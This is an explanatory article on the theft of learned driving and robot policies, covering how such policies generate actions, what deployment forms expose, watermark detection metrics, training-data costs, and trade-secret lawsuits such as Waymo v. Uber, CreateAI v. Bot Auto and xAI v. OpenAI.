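# Theft of robot and self-driving AI policies, and how their owners try to protect them

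## What a learned driving or robot policy is and how it reaches its users

In robotics and autonomous driving, a policy is a function that takes in observations, such as camera images, sensor readings and instructions, and returns actions. A learned policy is a neural network trained on data to perform this function, usually recordings of people driving or operating robots. The network stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that determine its output, and anyone who has the weights can run the policy. Stealing a policy means copying it, or reproducing its behaviour, without permission from whoever trained it. Copying avoids much of the cost of data and training, so owners try to keep the weights secret and limit what outsiders can learn from the policy's behaviour. They also look for ways to recognise copies. How well these protections work depends on how the policy produces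 its actions and what its users receive.

### From observations to actions

NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 2 Super* (2026) describes a driving policy with 34 billion parameters. In the configurations that NVIDIA validated, the model receives four successive frames from each of six cameras, along with a record of the car's recent motion. It returns a path of 64 waypoints, one every tenth of a second over the next 6.4 seconds, each with a position and an orientation. The model can also output text that explains the manoeuvre. In the earlier Alpamayo 1, the part of the network that generates actions outputs a sequence of steering and acceleration values, which software then converts into a path, according to *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026).

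π0.5, a model from the American company Physical Intelligence, is a common research example of a policy for robot arms. In *RoboQuest* (2026), a study of robots that search for, inspect and test objects, the policy receives three camera views of 224 × 224 pixels, readings of the robot's own position and posture (its proprioceptive state) and a written instruction. It first outputs the current subtask as text, then the movements that carry it out.

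Both are vision-language-action models (VLAs), large policies that take images and a written instruction and output robot or vehicle actions. A VLA normally outputs several future actions at once, called an action chunk. *STAR* (Zhao, Zhang et al., 2026) describes the usual cycle, in which the robot executes only the first few actions of each chunk. A policy might output 50 actions, and the robot might carry out ten before the policy computes a new chunk from fresh images.

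A world-action model first predicts how the scene will change, for example as future video frames, and then infers the action that would cause that change. *From World Models to World Action Models* (2026) uses the term more broadly, for any policy that, while running, couples its choice of action with a prediction of future observations, even if the network contains no separate model of the world. The two kinds of policy look alike from outside because both take observations and return action chunks.

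### How developers train a policy

Training usually starts with behaviour cloning, in which a policy learns to copy recorded actions. A person drives a car or steers a robot arm by remote control while a computer records the sensor data and the person's actions. An optimisation program then adjusts the weights until the network's output for each recorded observation is close to the recorded action. *MindDrive* (2025) reports that current driving VLAs learn mainly by this kind of imitation. The policy's output can match the recorded actions very closely. On the demonstrations in *RoboQuest*, the action chunks from π0.5 had a mean squared error of 0.0044, compared with 0.125 for a baseline that always output the average training action.

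The recorded actions in this procedure can come from another company's policy instead of a human demonstrator, so access to a policy's outputs can be enough to imitate it.

A large policy first learns from broad data, and a shorter round of training, called fine-tuning, then adapts it to a particular robot or task. Fine-tuning needs little data; for *Proxy Policy Steering* (2026), Ning, Wang and colleagues collected 50 demonstrations per manipulation task. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), the model card of a VLA for two-armed robots, reports that success on a robot new to the model rose from 24.4% to 75.6% as developers supplied more hours of data per task. The previous version reached only 33.3% on the same robot, so the starting model also mattered a great deal. Ning and colleagues found that fine-tuning on a few demonstrations could erase useful general behaviour,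 such as recovery from a failed grasp. Because fine-tuning needs little data, a stolen policy may be somewhat different by the time anyone examines it.

Reinforcement learning, the other common second stage, lets the policy act, scores the results and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. A car's possible paths form a continuous space that is hard to explore by trial and error. *MindDrive* therefore has the model choose among a limited set of decisions expressed in language, converts each decision into a path, and rewards good paths in the CARLA driving simulator. NVIDIA applied reinforcement learning to Alpamayo 2 Super after the initial training, and in November 2025 Physical Intelligence announced a method that uses it to raise the success rate and throughput of its policies on real tasks.

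### How a policy turns noise into movement

A driver who comes up behind a parked van can reasonably pull out around it or wait. A network that averaged the two could output a partial swerve that no driver would choose. Many current policies avoid this by generating one of several plausible action chunks, with random noise determining which.

Flow matching is a widely used way to do this. The policy draws a vector of random numbers from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. This vector is the latent seed, z. During training, the developer takes a recorded action chunk a and a random seed z and mixes them in a proportion set by a number t between 0 and 1:

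x(t) = (1 − t)z + ta

The mixture is pure noise z at t = 0 and the recorded action a at t = 1. The straight path between them has velocity a − z, which the network learns to predict from the mixture, t and the observation. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) gives this objective for Alpamayo. To produce a new action, the policy starts from new random noise and takes small steps, each in the direction the network predicts.

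Suppose the action is a single number instead of a chunk, the seed is −0.5, and the network predicts a constant velocity of 0.8. Five steps of length 0.2 each add 0.16, so the value moves through −0.34, −0.18, −0.02 and 0.14 to 0.30, which is the action. In practice, many recorded actions affect the prediction at the same noisy point, so the predicted velocity changes along the way and several steps are needed. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) used five, which took 8.75 of the 99 milliseconds for the whole computation. Diffusion policies work similarly. They learn to remove noise from corrupted actions, and they generate an action by starting from random noise and removing a little at a time.

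Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Watermark for Vision-Language-Action and World Action Models*, condense the process into one expression:

a = F(z; o)

Here o is the observation and F is the entire network, including all its steps. If the steps add no randomness, the same seed and observation always give the same action chunk. A world-action model follows the same scheme but first computes a predicted scene, h = W(z; o), and then an action, a = A(h; o). The seed is a good place for an owner to hide a signal because it influences every movement in the chunk and users normally never see it. Some designs obtain their starting point differently. *Δ Flow Matching for Robot Foundation Models* (2026) builds it from the robot's recently executed actions, which may leave an owner less freedom to choose it.

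A Gaussian policy is simpler and comes from older work on continuous control. The network outputs a mean action μ(o), and the policy adds random noise to it directly:

a = μ(o) + σε

The symbol ε is a draw from the same standard Gaussian distribution, and σ sets the size of the noise. If the mean steering angle is 2.0 degrees, σ is 0.1 and the draw is 1.5, the car steers at 2.15 degrees. An observer who can estimate the mean can subtract it to recover the noise. This doesn't work on a flow-matching policy, because the network combines the seed's components nonlinearly to produce an action. Someone who has the weights can still search for a seed that would reproduce an observed chunk.

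### What each form of deployment exposes

The form in which a company supplies a policy largely determines whether an outsider gets white-box access, which includes the model's weights and internal signals, or black-box access, which is limited to its inputs and outputs.

Some policies run on a computer inside the vehicle or robot. Gemini Robotics On-Device 2, which Google DeepMind published in July 2026, is designed to run locally on robots that have to work without an internet connection. Google DeepMind supplies it only to selected testers. Each robot that runs it stores a copy of the weights at the user's site. A user who can read the computer's storage or memory has white-box access, and the model card describes no encryption or other barrier against this.

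Cars have similar reasons to compute on board, but a full-size model may be too large. Alpamayo 2 Super occupied about 70 gigabytes of memory when NVIDIA measured it on a data-centre chip. NVIDIA intends it as a teacher for smaller models, which learn from its outputs (distillation) and then run in production vehicles. According to The Next Web's *Nvidia opens up Alpamayo 2, a driving model that reasons out loud*, those vehicles would use NVIDIA's DRIVE chips. A thief who took such a car apart would therefore get the smaller model but not Alpamayo 2 Super.

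A hosted API, an interface through which customers use a model over the internet, keeps the weights on the owner's servers. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* announced one on October 13, 2026. Customers upload recordings from their own robots, fine-tune a model on the company's computers and then run it through a hosted gateway, receiving only the model's actions. The owner can also log each request and cut off a customer whose requests look suspicious, which it cannot do when a robot works offline. The robot needs a good connection, and some early users had trouble with theirs. NVIDIA's *LLM Info* lists a hosted endpoint for the driving model Alpamayo R1.5.

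The sealed package lies between the two, running on a customer's premises while its weights stay hidden. Liu and colleagues describe a customer who can forward such a package's outputs or alter them before they reach the robot, but cannot retrain the policy or replace the component that draws the seed. TMTPost's *机器人领域的OpenAI，来了？*, a Chinese trade article from October 2026 about selling robot "brains", lists private deployment, meaning on-site installation, among the demands that vendors often have to deal with. The customer has physical control of the machine, and access remains black-box only as long as the seal holds.

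Open release gives everyone white-box access. NVIDIA published the weights of Alpamayo 2 Super on August 4, 2026 under a licence that permits fine-tuning and commercial redistribution. NVIDIA told developers that companies may also sell models distilled from it without further permission, and that its outputs carry no licence conditions. Copying such a model is not theft if the copier follows the licence. The same company often has both open and closed models. Physical Intelligence, for example, released the weights of its first model, π0, in February 2025 and now offers its latest models through the API. Liu and colleagues note that production policies are usually private derivatives, which a company makes by adapting a base policy with its own demonstrations and customers' data. Two companies can therefore have similar policies because both started from the same public weights, and anyone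 alleging theft has to rule that out.

Black-box access can reveal more or less about a policy. Ning and colleagues worked with a base policy whose weights were hidden from them, but which returned the predicted velocity at every step of generation. This reveals far more than the finished action does. A person who can only record what a robot does sees less than an API customer. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, for example, π0.5 output 32 numbers per time step, but a single-arm robot used only seven of them and a two-armed robot 14. The robot's software may also smooth, clip or delay the commands before they reach the motors.

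### Routes to a copy, and the detection of one

An employee or an intruder might copy a policy by taking the weight files from the owner's computers. Someone who has a vehicle, a robot or an on-site package can try to extract the weights from the hardware. Another method is to record what the policy does in many situations and train a new network to imitate it. The first two methods give an exact copy. Imitation needs only black-box access, but the new network has different weights and may only partly match the original's behaviour. A hosted API prevents extraction from hardware but not the other two methods.

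Some protections aim to prevent copying, for instance by encrypting the weights or limiting the number of queries. Others help the owner prove afterwards that a suspect model is a copy. The owner may have put a watermark into the model, which is a secret signal that can be revealed with a key, or may look for a fingerprint, which is a distinctive trait that the owner did not add on purpose. These methods do not stop a copier from using the policy in the meantime, and they require some access to the suspect model. Liu and colleagues assume that a court or regulator might authorise this access.

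Tests of this second kind usually give each suspect model a score, with higher scores suggesting a copy, and flag every model above a threshold. The true-positive rate is the share of copies that the test flags. The false-positive rate is the share of models that are not copies but are flagged anyway. Suppose an auditor tries a test on four known copies, which score 9, 7, 6 and 3, and on five models that are not copies, which score 5, 4, 2, 2 and 1. With the threshold at 4.5, the test flags three of the four copies and one of the five other models, for a true-positive rate of 0.75 and a false-positive rate of 0.20. Lowering the threshold to 2.5 catches all four copies but raises the false-positive rate to 0.40.

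The AUC (area under the curve) measures how well the scores separate copies from innocent models, without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen copy scores higher than a randomly chosen innocent model, counting ties as half. The example contains 4 × 5 = 20 such pairs, and the copy scores higher in 18 of them, so the AUC is 0.90. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 means perfect separation.

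A test used to accuse someone of theft needs a very low false-positive rate. If an auditor screens 1,000 innocent models and ten copies with a test that catches every copy and has a false-positive rate of 1%, the auditor will accuse about 20 models, half of them wrongly. Researchers therefore often report the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 1%, and a test with a respectable AUC can still do poorly on that measure. Liu and colleagues tested their watermark on π0.5 with the robot's commands clipped to a limited range, pooling evidence from 16 rollouts (complete runs of a task). In one such setting the AUC was 0.93, but at a false-positive rate of 1% the test caught only 39% of the copies.

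## Why these policies are worth stealing

A company building a driving or robot policy has to collect data, prepare it for training, pay for computing and show that the finished system is safe. A thief avoids some of these costs. Most published figures are company-wide totals, but they show the scale of what a thief might save.

### What developers spend

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, collects data with its own fleet. In late October 2026 Alphabet's chief executive said the fleet had driven more than 300 million autonomous miles, according to a Chinese news item, 观点新媒体's *Alphabet：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超3亿英里* (2026). The fleet adds about 50 million miles every quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). DiMauro's *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (2026) reports that Waymo had 4,000 vehicles in October and planned to have 20,000 by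 the end of 2027, paid for partly with $5 billion of new debt. The same cars carry paying passengers, so only part of this spending is a cost of data. Mileage is also only a rough measure of training data, since a company doesn't have to keep or train on every mile.

Robot developers have smaller fleets and depend more on investors. Physical Intelligence, which had no revenue yet, was in talks in October 2026 to raise at least $1 billion at a valuation of about $20 billion (Dina, *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet*, 2026). Generalist, another American developer of general robot models, raised $400 million at a $2 billion valuation in June (Dotson, *Generalist AI raises $400M at $2B valuation*, 2026). These valuations reflect expected profits, so they are a poor guide to what a model cost to make.

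Figure, which makes humanoid robots, has published more about its spending. It runs an app called Index, through which people upload videos of themselves doing housework and other jobs. *Introducing Index* reports that Figure has paid these contributors $15 million for more than 16 million videos, or about 94 cents each. The company committed to spending over $1 billion on data and computing in the following 12 months. It then announced an initial $3.5 billion computing commitment with the data-centre company Nscale. Figure said its progress was limited largely by data and computing.

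Raw footage also needs filtering, labelling and conversion into a form a training program can use. An unnamed industry expert quoted in EconoTimes' *Robot Data Vendors Face High Processing Costs and Resale Limits* said this preparation costs 500 to 700 yuan per hour of footage, compared with about 100 yuan for filming.

Validating a policy also costs money, and part of that cost recurs in each new place. Waymo planned to map a city's streets and run tests with specialist drivers at the wheel before launching in Germany, according to AFP's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026).

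### Why the data is scarce

Developers of language models could start with text that people had already written. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) scraped from the internet, and Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that about 300 trillion tokens of good, accessible text existed. Robotics has no comparable public stock of data, as Potter points out in *How to Train Your Robot* (2026). Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task*, an interview with two Physical Intelligence researchers, gives this as Physical Intelligence's reason for recording its own data.

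There is plenty of video of people doing tasks such as folding shirts, but it doesn't include the joint angles or motor commands that behaviour cloning needs. A car with the right equipment records both images and actions whenever someone drives it, though it may take a great many miles to capture rare events. Data for robot arms usually comes from teleoperation, in which a person controls the arm remotely. The Los Angeles Times' *Silicon Valley's humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026) describes an operator who can spend eight hours a day pouring the same cup of coffee.

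Teleoperation does not get much cheaper with scale, because each additional hour needs a robot, a trained operator and a prepared scene. *HumanScale* (2026), a study of video as training data for robots, concludes that teleoperation data grows only in proportion to the fleet and the budget. The data can also be hard to buy. Figure tried to buy it before building Index, but suppliers could not meet its needs for volume, variety and quality, according to 智东西's *Figure正式发布Index* (2026), a report in the Chinese technology press.

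Some developers now get around the shortage of robot data by filming people. Generalist pretrained its model GEN-1 on half a million hours of recordings from wearable devices and no robot data. Dyna Robotics (2026) announced a world-action model pretrained on more than a million hours of first-person video. *HumanScale* used a 5,000-hour selection of such video, more than any open teleoperation dataset contains, and found that it could be better for pretraining than data from real robots.

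This makes robot hours less of a bottleneck, but someone still has to record people and prepare the footage. If the expert's figures are right, an hour of finished human video costs 600 to 800 yuan in China, close to one Chinese price of 800 yuan for an hour of teleoperated data. Robot data is also still needed later. EconoTimes notes that one project reporting gains from human video also used matched human and robot demonstrations, then trained further on robots.

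### What 10,000 robot hours cost

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *PyRUA-DataFarm*, give enough detail to estimate the labour cost of teleoperation in North America. In their own recordings of five two-armed tasks, an episode took 36 to 65 seconds of the operator's time, including resets and pauses, and yielded 11 to 28 seconds of data. Their assumptions about wages, discarded episodes and supervision lead to this formula for the cost of one usable hour:

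C = (T/D) × w(1 + s)/(1 − d) + 3600p/D

T is the operator's time per episode and D is the length of the resulting recording, both in seconds. The hourly wage is w, supervision and quality review add a fraction s to that wage, and d is the fraction of episodes discarded. Post-processing costs p per usable episode. The table shows the calculation for T = 50 and D = 20, using Zhang and colleagues' central values for the other variables.

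| Item | Assumption | Per usable hour of data |
|---|---|---|
| Operator time before discards | 50 seconds of work for 20 seconds of data | 2.5 hours |
| Operator time after discards | 25% of episodes discarded | 3.33 hours |
| Operator wages | $40 an hour | $133 |
| Supervision and quality review | 45% of wages | $60 |
| Post-processing | $0.30 for each of 180 episodes | $54 |
| Total labour and processing | | $247 |

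At this rate, 10,000 usable hours cost $2.47 million. Collecting them takes about 33,300 hours of operator time, so 17 robot stations running 2,000 hours a year could finish in a year. *HumanScale* puts the price of a low-cost ALOHA station at about $20,000, so 17 stations add $340,000 and bring the total to about $2.8 million. That total excludes rent, setup and operator training.

The cost depends heavily on the task and the wage. Zhang and colleagues calculate an average of $286 per usable hour across their five tasks, with a range of $190 to $520 under their low and high assumptions. At those rates, 10,000 hours would cost between $1.9 million and $5.2 million. At the Chinese full-service price of 800 yuan ($117) an hour, they would cost $1.17 million.

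Other researchers' records suggest that the assumed operator time is reasonable, or somewhat low. *Zetta-RSR* (2026), a method for improving VLAs after their initial training, reports 64 person-hours spent on 24 hours of recordings, or 2.7 person-hours for each hour. *Synthesizing Dexterous Robot Demonstrations from Human Videos via Virtual Try-On* (2026) describes a two-person setup that produced only 14 minutes of data per person-hour, or 4.3 person-hours for each hour of data. One person filming human demonstrations recorded 45 minutes in an hour.

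A few million dollars is a small sum for companies that raise hundreds of millions. But at Zhang and colleagues' average cost, half a million hours of teleoperation, the amount of data behind GEN-1, would cost $143 million in labour and processing alone. A small firm could afford to record one narrow task many times but would struggle to pay for data as broad as a large company's.

Simulation may reduce the cost of training data. Zhang and colleagues had an AI coding agent rebuild each task in a simulator from a single recording of the real scene, then used a video model to make the simulated camera views look real. An hour of this data cost $107 on average. Policies trained only on it succeeded in 93 of 100 trials on the real robot, compared with 84 for policies trained on the same number of teleoperated episodes. With a new tablecloth and coloured lighting, the scores were 87 and 46. The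 experiment covered five tasks on one robot, and the method needs a simulator that can reproduce the physical skill. If it works more widely, a rival could make some of its training data for less than teleoperation costs, and would have less reason to steal a policy.

### What a copy carries over

Stolen weights give a thief much of what the owner bought with its data and computing. Generalist's *GEN-1*, published in April 2026, gives some idea of the value. On a set of manual tasks, the company's previous model, GEN-0, succeeded 64% of the time on average after fine-tuning, compared with 19% for a version without pretraining. GEN-1 reached 99% with only about one hour of robot data for each task. Generalist ran these tests itself on selected tasks, and acknowledges that GEN-1 doesn't reach such rates on everything. Even so, a thief with a comparable pretrained model could adapt it to a new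 task with an hour of recordings, at a labour cost of a few hundred dollars, without paying for the far more expensive pretraining.

A thief who took only the weights may have to rebuild the software around the network to reproduce the full performance. Generalist calls GEN-1 a system because much of its ability comes from this software, including its method for running the model in real time.

A policy also depends on the sensors that supplied its training data. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) argues that cameras alone are not enough for full autonomy, and Waymo's cars also use lidar (laser ranging) and radar. A rival whose cars had only cameras could not give a copied Waymo policy all the inputs it was trained on. The rival would have to install similar sensors in similar positions or retrain the network on data from its own cars.

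For robots, the equivalent problem is adapting a policy to a different body, and this seems to be getting easier. Physical Intelligence reported that its π0.7 model folded clothes with two industrial UR5e arms, although every folding demonstration in its training came from much smaller, hobby-grade robots. The model had already trained on the industrial arms, but for other tasks. GEN-1 was trained without robot data until fine-tuning, when it learned each robot's body and the task together from the same hour of data.

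A thief who takes only the weights does not get the maps, which are separate files. If the driving software relies on detailed maps, the thief also has to steal the maps or survey every city they want to operate in.

Safety evidence transfers poorly because a record of few crashes over many millions of miles describes a complete service, with particular cars, sensors, maps, software and staff. If a thief changes any of these, the record is much weaker evidence of how its own cars will behave. The thief could hardly cite the record anyway, because it would have to explain why another company's crash statistics applied to its model. Regulatory approval belongs to the company that obtained it. California, for instance, issues driverless-car permits to individual companies, so a thief would have to apply for its own and gather supporting evidence.

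A copy also stops improving unless the copier has its own source of data. At Waymo's current rate, a policy stolen when the fleet had driven 300 million miles would be 50 million miles behind after one quarter. If Waymo reaches 20,000 cars and each drives as much as today's do, the fleet will add 250 million miles every quarter. Robot companies have a similar advantage. Physical Intelligence expects to learn from its API customers where its models fail and to use this in the next generation.

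Theft is therefore likely to save a robot company more than it would save a robotaxi operator. A firm that already has robot arms in a warehouse could fine-tune a copied policy and start using it, while a robotaxi operator would still need vehicles, city maps, local testing and driving permits.

### Open models and the ageing of secrets

A company can now download a capable policy, such as π0, π0.5 or Alpamayo 2 Super, so a thief gains only the stolen model's advantage over the best legal alternative. If the two perform equally well, theft brings legal risk for almost no benefit.

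The gap between proprietary and open models can still be large. In Generalist's comparison, the proprietary GEN-1 folded a box in 12.1 seconds and the open π0 took about 34 seconds to fold an identical one, so GEN-1 was 2.8 times as fast. The comparison is for one task, and it is between a π0 result and a model from 2026. GEN-0, also proprietary, took about as long as π0, so being proprietary didn't in itself make a model faster.

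Open models also improve after their release, because anyone can work on them. Multiverse Computing shrank π0.5 by 60% and fine-tuned it. The company reports that the result scored 30.8% on the MolmoSpaces benchmark, compared with 20.5% for the original, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Robotics & physical AI*. The smaller model runs on a cheap onboard computer with 8 gigabytes of memory, which was too little for the original. Both scores are low, so a closed model could still be much better.

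Companies still keep many of their strongest models private. *Towards Backdoor-Based Ownership Verification for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attributes this kind of secrecy to the lack of practical ways to protect a released VLA model. Companies probably also have a commercial reason, since giving away their best models would leave them with less to sell.

Designs also change quickly, which reduces what a thief can gain. Generalist's *Beyond World Models* (2026) dates the popularity of VLAs to 2023–2025 and the rise of world models to early 2026. Generalist introduced GEN-1 five months after GEN-0, so someone who had stolen GEN-0 would soon have been well behind. The trade-secret case CreateAI v. Bot Auto also raises the question of how quickly such secrets lose their value.

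An outdated policy can still be useful, because a thief can train a newer network on its outputs, though this takes more computing and suitable observations. The recordings it was trained on stay valuable longer, because a company can reuse them each time it changes its network design, as Generalist did when it trained GEN-1 from scratch on an enlarged dataset. A thief who expects designs to keep changing therefore has good reason to take the training data as well as the weights.

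## Theft by insiders and the protection of trade-secret law

Engineers who work on a policy often need access to its code, data or weights, so they can copy them without breaking in. The best-known lawsuits over stolen self-driving and robot technology concern engineers who joined a competitor or founded one. Their former employers have relied mainly on trade-secret law. Lawyers interviewed for Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* in October 2026 said such suits are popular because companies are competing for engineers and AI lacks other intellectual-property protection.

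### What counts as a trade secret

The US Defend Trade Secrets Act protects information that has economic value because competitors do not know it and cannot readily find it out, provided the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. To win a lawsuit, the owner must also prove misappropriation. This includes acquiring a secret by improper means, such as theft, bribery or persuading someone to break a duty of confidentiality, and disclosing or using a secret obtained in that way. It is lawful to develop the same information independently or to reverse engineer a product, which means working out how it functions by studying it or taking it apart.

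The weights of a leading model and the private methods used to train it comfortably meet these conditions, according to *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*, a commentary by the Boston law firm Beck Reed Riden. The same reasoning should apply to a driving or robot policy whose owner keeps the weights private. Weights that a company has published, such as those of Alpamayo 2 Super, are no longer secret, but a private version fine-tuned from them could be.

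Training recordings can qualify as trade secrets even if they show public streets, because a rival would have to spend heavily to collect them again. Private source code qualifies too, apart from any open-source parts. Labelling methods are harder to judge. Every developer knows that people can mark cars and pedestrians in images, but a company's detailed rules for unusual cases may be secret. Courts expect a plaintiff to describe its secret precisely enough to distinguish it from common knowledge.

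xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, gave examples of reasonable measures when it sued its competitor OpenAI. As Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* recounts, xAI restricted its model code to a small group, required multi-factor authentication and monitored unusual downloads. Employees signed confidentiality agreements, and those who left had to certify that they had returned or deleted company material. A company whose policy runs on customers' robots would probably also have to protect the copies stored there. If it handed out readable weight files without any confidentiality terms, it would struggle to call them secret.

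Copyright suits weights less well than trade-secret law does because it requires a human author. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, notes that copyright can cover a model's software code, which people write. An optimisation program sets the weights, so a court might find too little human authorship in them. A patent can protect a network design or a training method, but it doesn't normally cover the numbers in a weight file, and the owner has to publish how the invention works. Publication can also weaken a later claim to secrecy. When the trucking company CreateAI sued its competitor Bot Auto, Bot Auto replied that CreateAI's patents had disclosed some of the alleged secrets. The Stanford NPE Litigation Database lists a separate patent case that CreateAI brought against Bot Auto in federal court.

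### Disputes over cars, trucks and robots

Waymo sued Uber in February 2017 over designs for lidar sensors. It alleged that Anthony Levandowski, one of its engineers, had downloaded about 14,000 confidential files before founding a self-driving truck company that Uber then bought. Waymo had records of the downloads, and a supplier had accidentally sent it a drawing of an Uber circuit board that resembled Waymo's. Uber settled for $245 million in February 2018, before the fifth day of testimony, according to World IP Review's *Tesla settles Proception dispute as robotics tensions rise*. The jury therefore never decided whether Uber had used the files. Levandowski later pleaded guilty to stealing a trade secret and received a presidential pardon.

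The dispute between Tesla and Proception, a start-up that makes robot hands, also concerned hardware. In a June 2025 complaint, Tesla alleged that an engineer on its Optimus humanoid robot had downloaded confidential files to two phones and founded Proception within a week of leaving. Tesla noted that Proception announced a working hand about five months later. World IP Review reported on July 1, 2026 that the parties had settled. Tesla therefore did not have to prove at trial that the hand used its designs.

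In an earlier case, brought in 2019, Tesla alleged that Guangzhi Cao had copied the source code of Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, to a personal cloud account before joining the Chinese carmaker Xpeng. Cao admitted uploading code but denied giving any to Xpeng, which was not a defendant. He settled in 2021 by paying Tesla an undisclosed sum, and Tesla never established that a competitor had benefited from the copying.

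Valeo, a French car-parts supplier, had unusually direct evidence against NVIDIA. The two companies were working on a project for Mercedes-Benz when a Valeo engineer moved to NVIDIA in 2021. During a later video call, Valeo employees recognised their company's source code, word for word, on the engineer's screen. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Settles Trade Secrets Case Over Engineer Who Stole Data* (2025) reports that the companies settled on undisclosed terms in December 2025, a month before the scheduled trial. The call showed that the engineer still had the code, but a trial would also have had to examine how much NVIDIA's products depended on it.

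CreateAI had no comparable evidence against Bot Auto. CreateAI, a pioneer of self-driving trucks formerly called TuSimple, dismissed its co-founder and chief executive, Xiaodi Hou, in October 2022 and closed its US operations the following year. Hou then founded Bot Auto. CreateAI sued in October 2024, arguing that Bot Auto could not have progressed so quickly without CreateAI's trade secrets. Transport Topics' *Former TuSimple CEO Hou Scores Legal Victory Against Company* lists the technologies at issue as sensors and perception, decision-making, and automatic safety systems. According to Bot Auto's *Brief of Appellee* (2025), CreateAI presented no forensic evidence of copied files and never reviewed the source code that Bot Auto offered for inspection.

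A Texas judge refused a temporary injunction in December 2024, and the state's Fifteenth Court of Appeals upheld the refusal on September 15, 2026. 600 Commerce, a blog about Texas business litigation, quotes several of the court's reasons. CreateAI had shown the types and positions of its sensors in a 2022 investor presentation, so they were not secret. Backup systems were not a trade secret in themselves, and similar steering requirements would show only what standard two products had to meet, not how their engineers met it. The court also questioned whether CreateAI would suffer any harm that a reasonable royalty could not repair. The appeal decided only whether the judge had acted within her discretion, not the outcome of the lawsuit.

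The known allegations in these five disputes concern hardware designs, source code and engineering know-how. None centres on trained weights, so courts have had few chances to decide how trade-secret law applies to a stolen policy. One likely reason weights are not central is that the oldest cases date from when driving systems relied more on hand-written code and less on a single large network.

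### How know-how loses its value

The part of the Texas ruling most relevant to owners of learned policies concerns the labelling of training data. TuSimple used convolutional neural networks, which learn to recognise patterns in an image by applying small filters across it. Workers drew a rectangle around each person or car in the footage, and the network learned from these labels. TuSimple used different networks for camera images and for the three-dimensional measurements from lidar, and had to collect and label data for each. It also needed software to combine their results.

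Bot Auto uses a transformer, the type of network behind ChatGPT. In Hou's account, developers hide one image in a sequence, have the network predict it, and adjust the network according to whether the prediction is right. The recording supplies the correct answer, so nobody has to label the images. A single transformer can also take in data from all the truck's sensors, so the truck doesn't need separate networks. Hou testified that material for the older networks was "intrinsically incompatible" with the new technology (Brown, 2026, *What happens to a trade secret when technology moves on?*).

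CreateAI pointed out that both companies used "red" and "green" categories. The court considered this similarity too general to show that Bot Auto had taken CreateAI's much more detailed scheme. It also found evidence that Bot Auto had no use for the scheme because it didn't need large-scale manual labelling. If a defendant has no use for a secret, a plaintiff will find it hard to show that the defendant is using it or is likely to.

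This reasoning has limits. Brown stresses that the court did not set a general rule that obsolete technology loses protection. Much of the technical evidence came from Hou, who had an obvious interest in the result. The change in training method mattered at least as much as the change in network. Developers can also train transformers on labelled images, and a company that did so might find another firm's labelling rules useful.

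In another case, a company that supplies labelled data to AI developers allegedly obtained a competitor's information while interviewing and hiring the competitor's employee. A federal judge in California barred the defendants from using, disclosing or destroying the information, according to Mealey's *Preliminary Injunction Granted In Trade Secrets Case Between 2 AI Data Platforms* (2026). The companies sold similar services, so the information was presumably of immediate use.

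The age of a policy owner's trade secret matters less than whether a competitor's current methods can still use it. For example, rules for labelling robot demonstrations would be worth little to a company that trains mainly on unlabelled video, but the original recordings of the demonstrations would keep more of their value.

### Proving that a stolen file shaped a network

Suppose a rival adds 10,000 stolen driving clips to a training set of one million. During training, a single clip can affect millions of weights, and later clips change the same weights, so no separate part of the finished network corresponds to the stolen 1%. An expert could retrain the network without those clips and compare the results, but this might cost as much as the original training. Two training runs also usually differ a little because of random choices, which could hide the effect of the clips.

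An owner probably doesn't need to prove how the clips affected the finished policy. Records showing that the rival loaded them into its training program would be strong evidence of use. The table lists evidence an owner might look for after different kinds of theft.

| Stolen material | How a rival might use it | Evidence that could show this |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Run them directly or fine-tune them | Matching files, or close similarities between the two sets of weights |
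| Recordings | Add them to a training set | Copies in storage, lists of training files, logs of training runs |
| Source code | Copy it into its own software | Matching passages, shared errors, the history of code changes |
| Labelling rules or training methods | Give them to its own staff | Internal instructions, messages, changes in practice soon after a hire |

Most of this evidence is on the rival's computers. In a US civil case, the owner normally gets access to it through discovery, when each side has to hand over relevant material. A judge can dismiss the case before then if the complaint lacks enough facts to make misappropriation plausible. Tests of a policy's outputs, which later sections cover, could help an owner avoid dismissal because some of them do not require the rival's files.

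xAI's case against OpenAI failed before discovery could settle such questions. Eight xAI engineers and executives left in the summer of 2025, and nearly all of them went to OpenAI, according to Courthouse News. xAI sued that September. It alleged that one engineer, Xuechen Li, had uploaded its entire source code to a personal cloud account, and that another, Jimmy Fraiture, had copied code to a personal device before joining OpenAI.

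Judge Rita Lin dismissed the complaint in February 2026 because it described the employees' actions but not OpenAI's. In her view, merely possessing a trade secret was not misappropriation. Law360's *Judge Skeptical Of XAI's Claims In OpenAI Trade Secrets Suit* reports that she said copying code to a personal device did not show that Fraiture had used it at OpenAI.

xAI revised the complaint, alleging that OpenAI had persuaded Li to reveal secrets during recruitment. Lin dismissed it again on June 15, this time without permission to amend, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports. Her order, quoted in MLex's *Musk's xAI loses US trade secret case against OpenAI* (2026), describes asking a candidate about previous work as "a routine part of the hiring process". She also found that xAI had not shown that OpenAI's engineers knew Li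 might have disclosed anything confidential, according to Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

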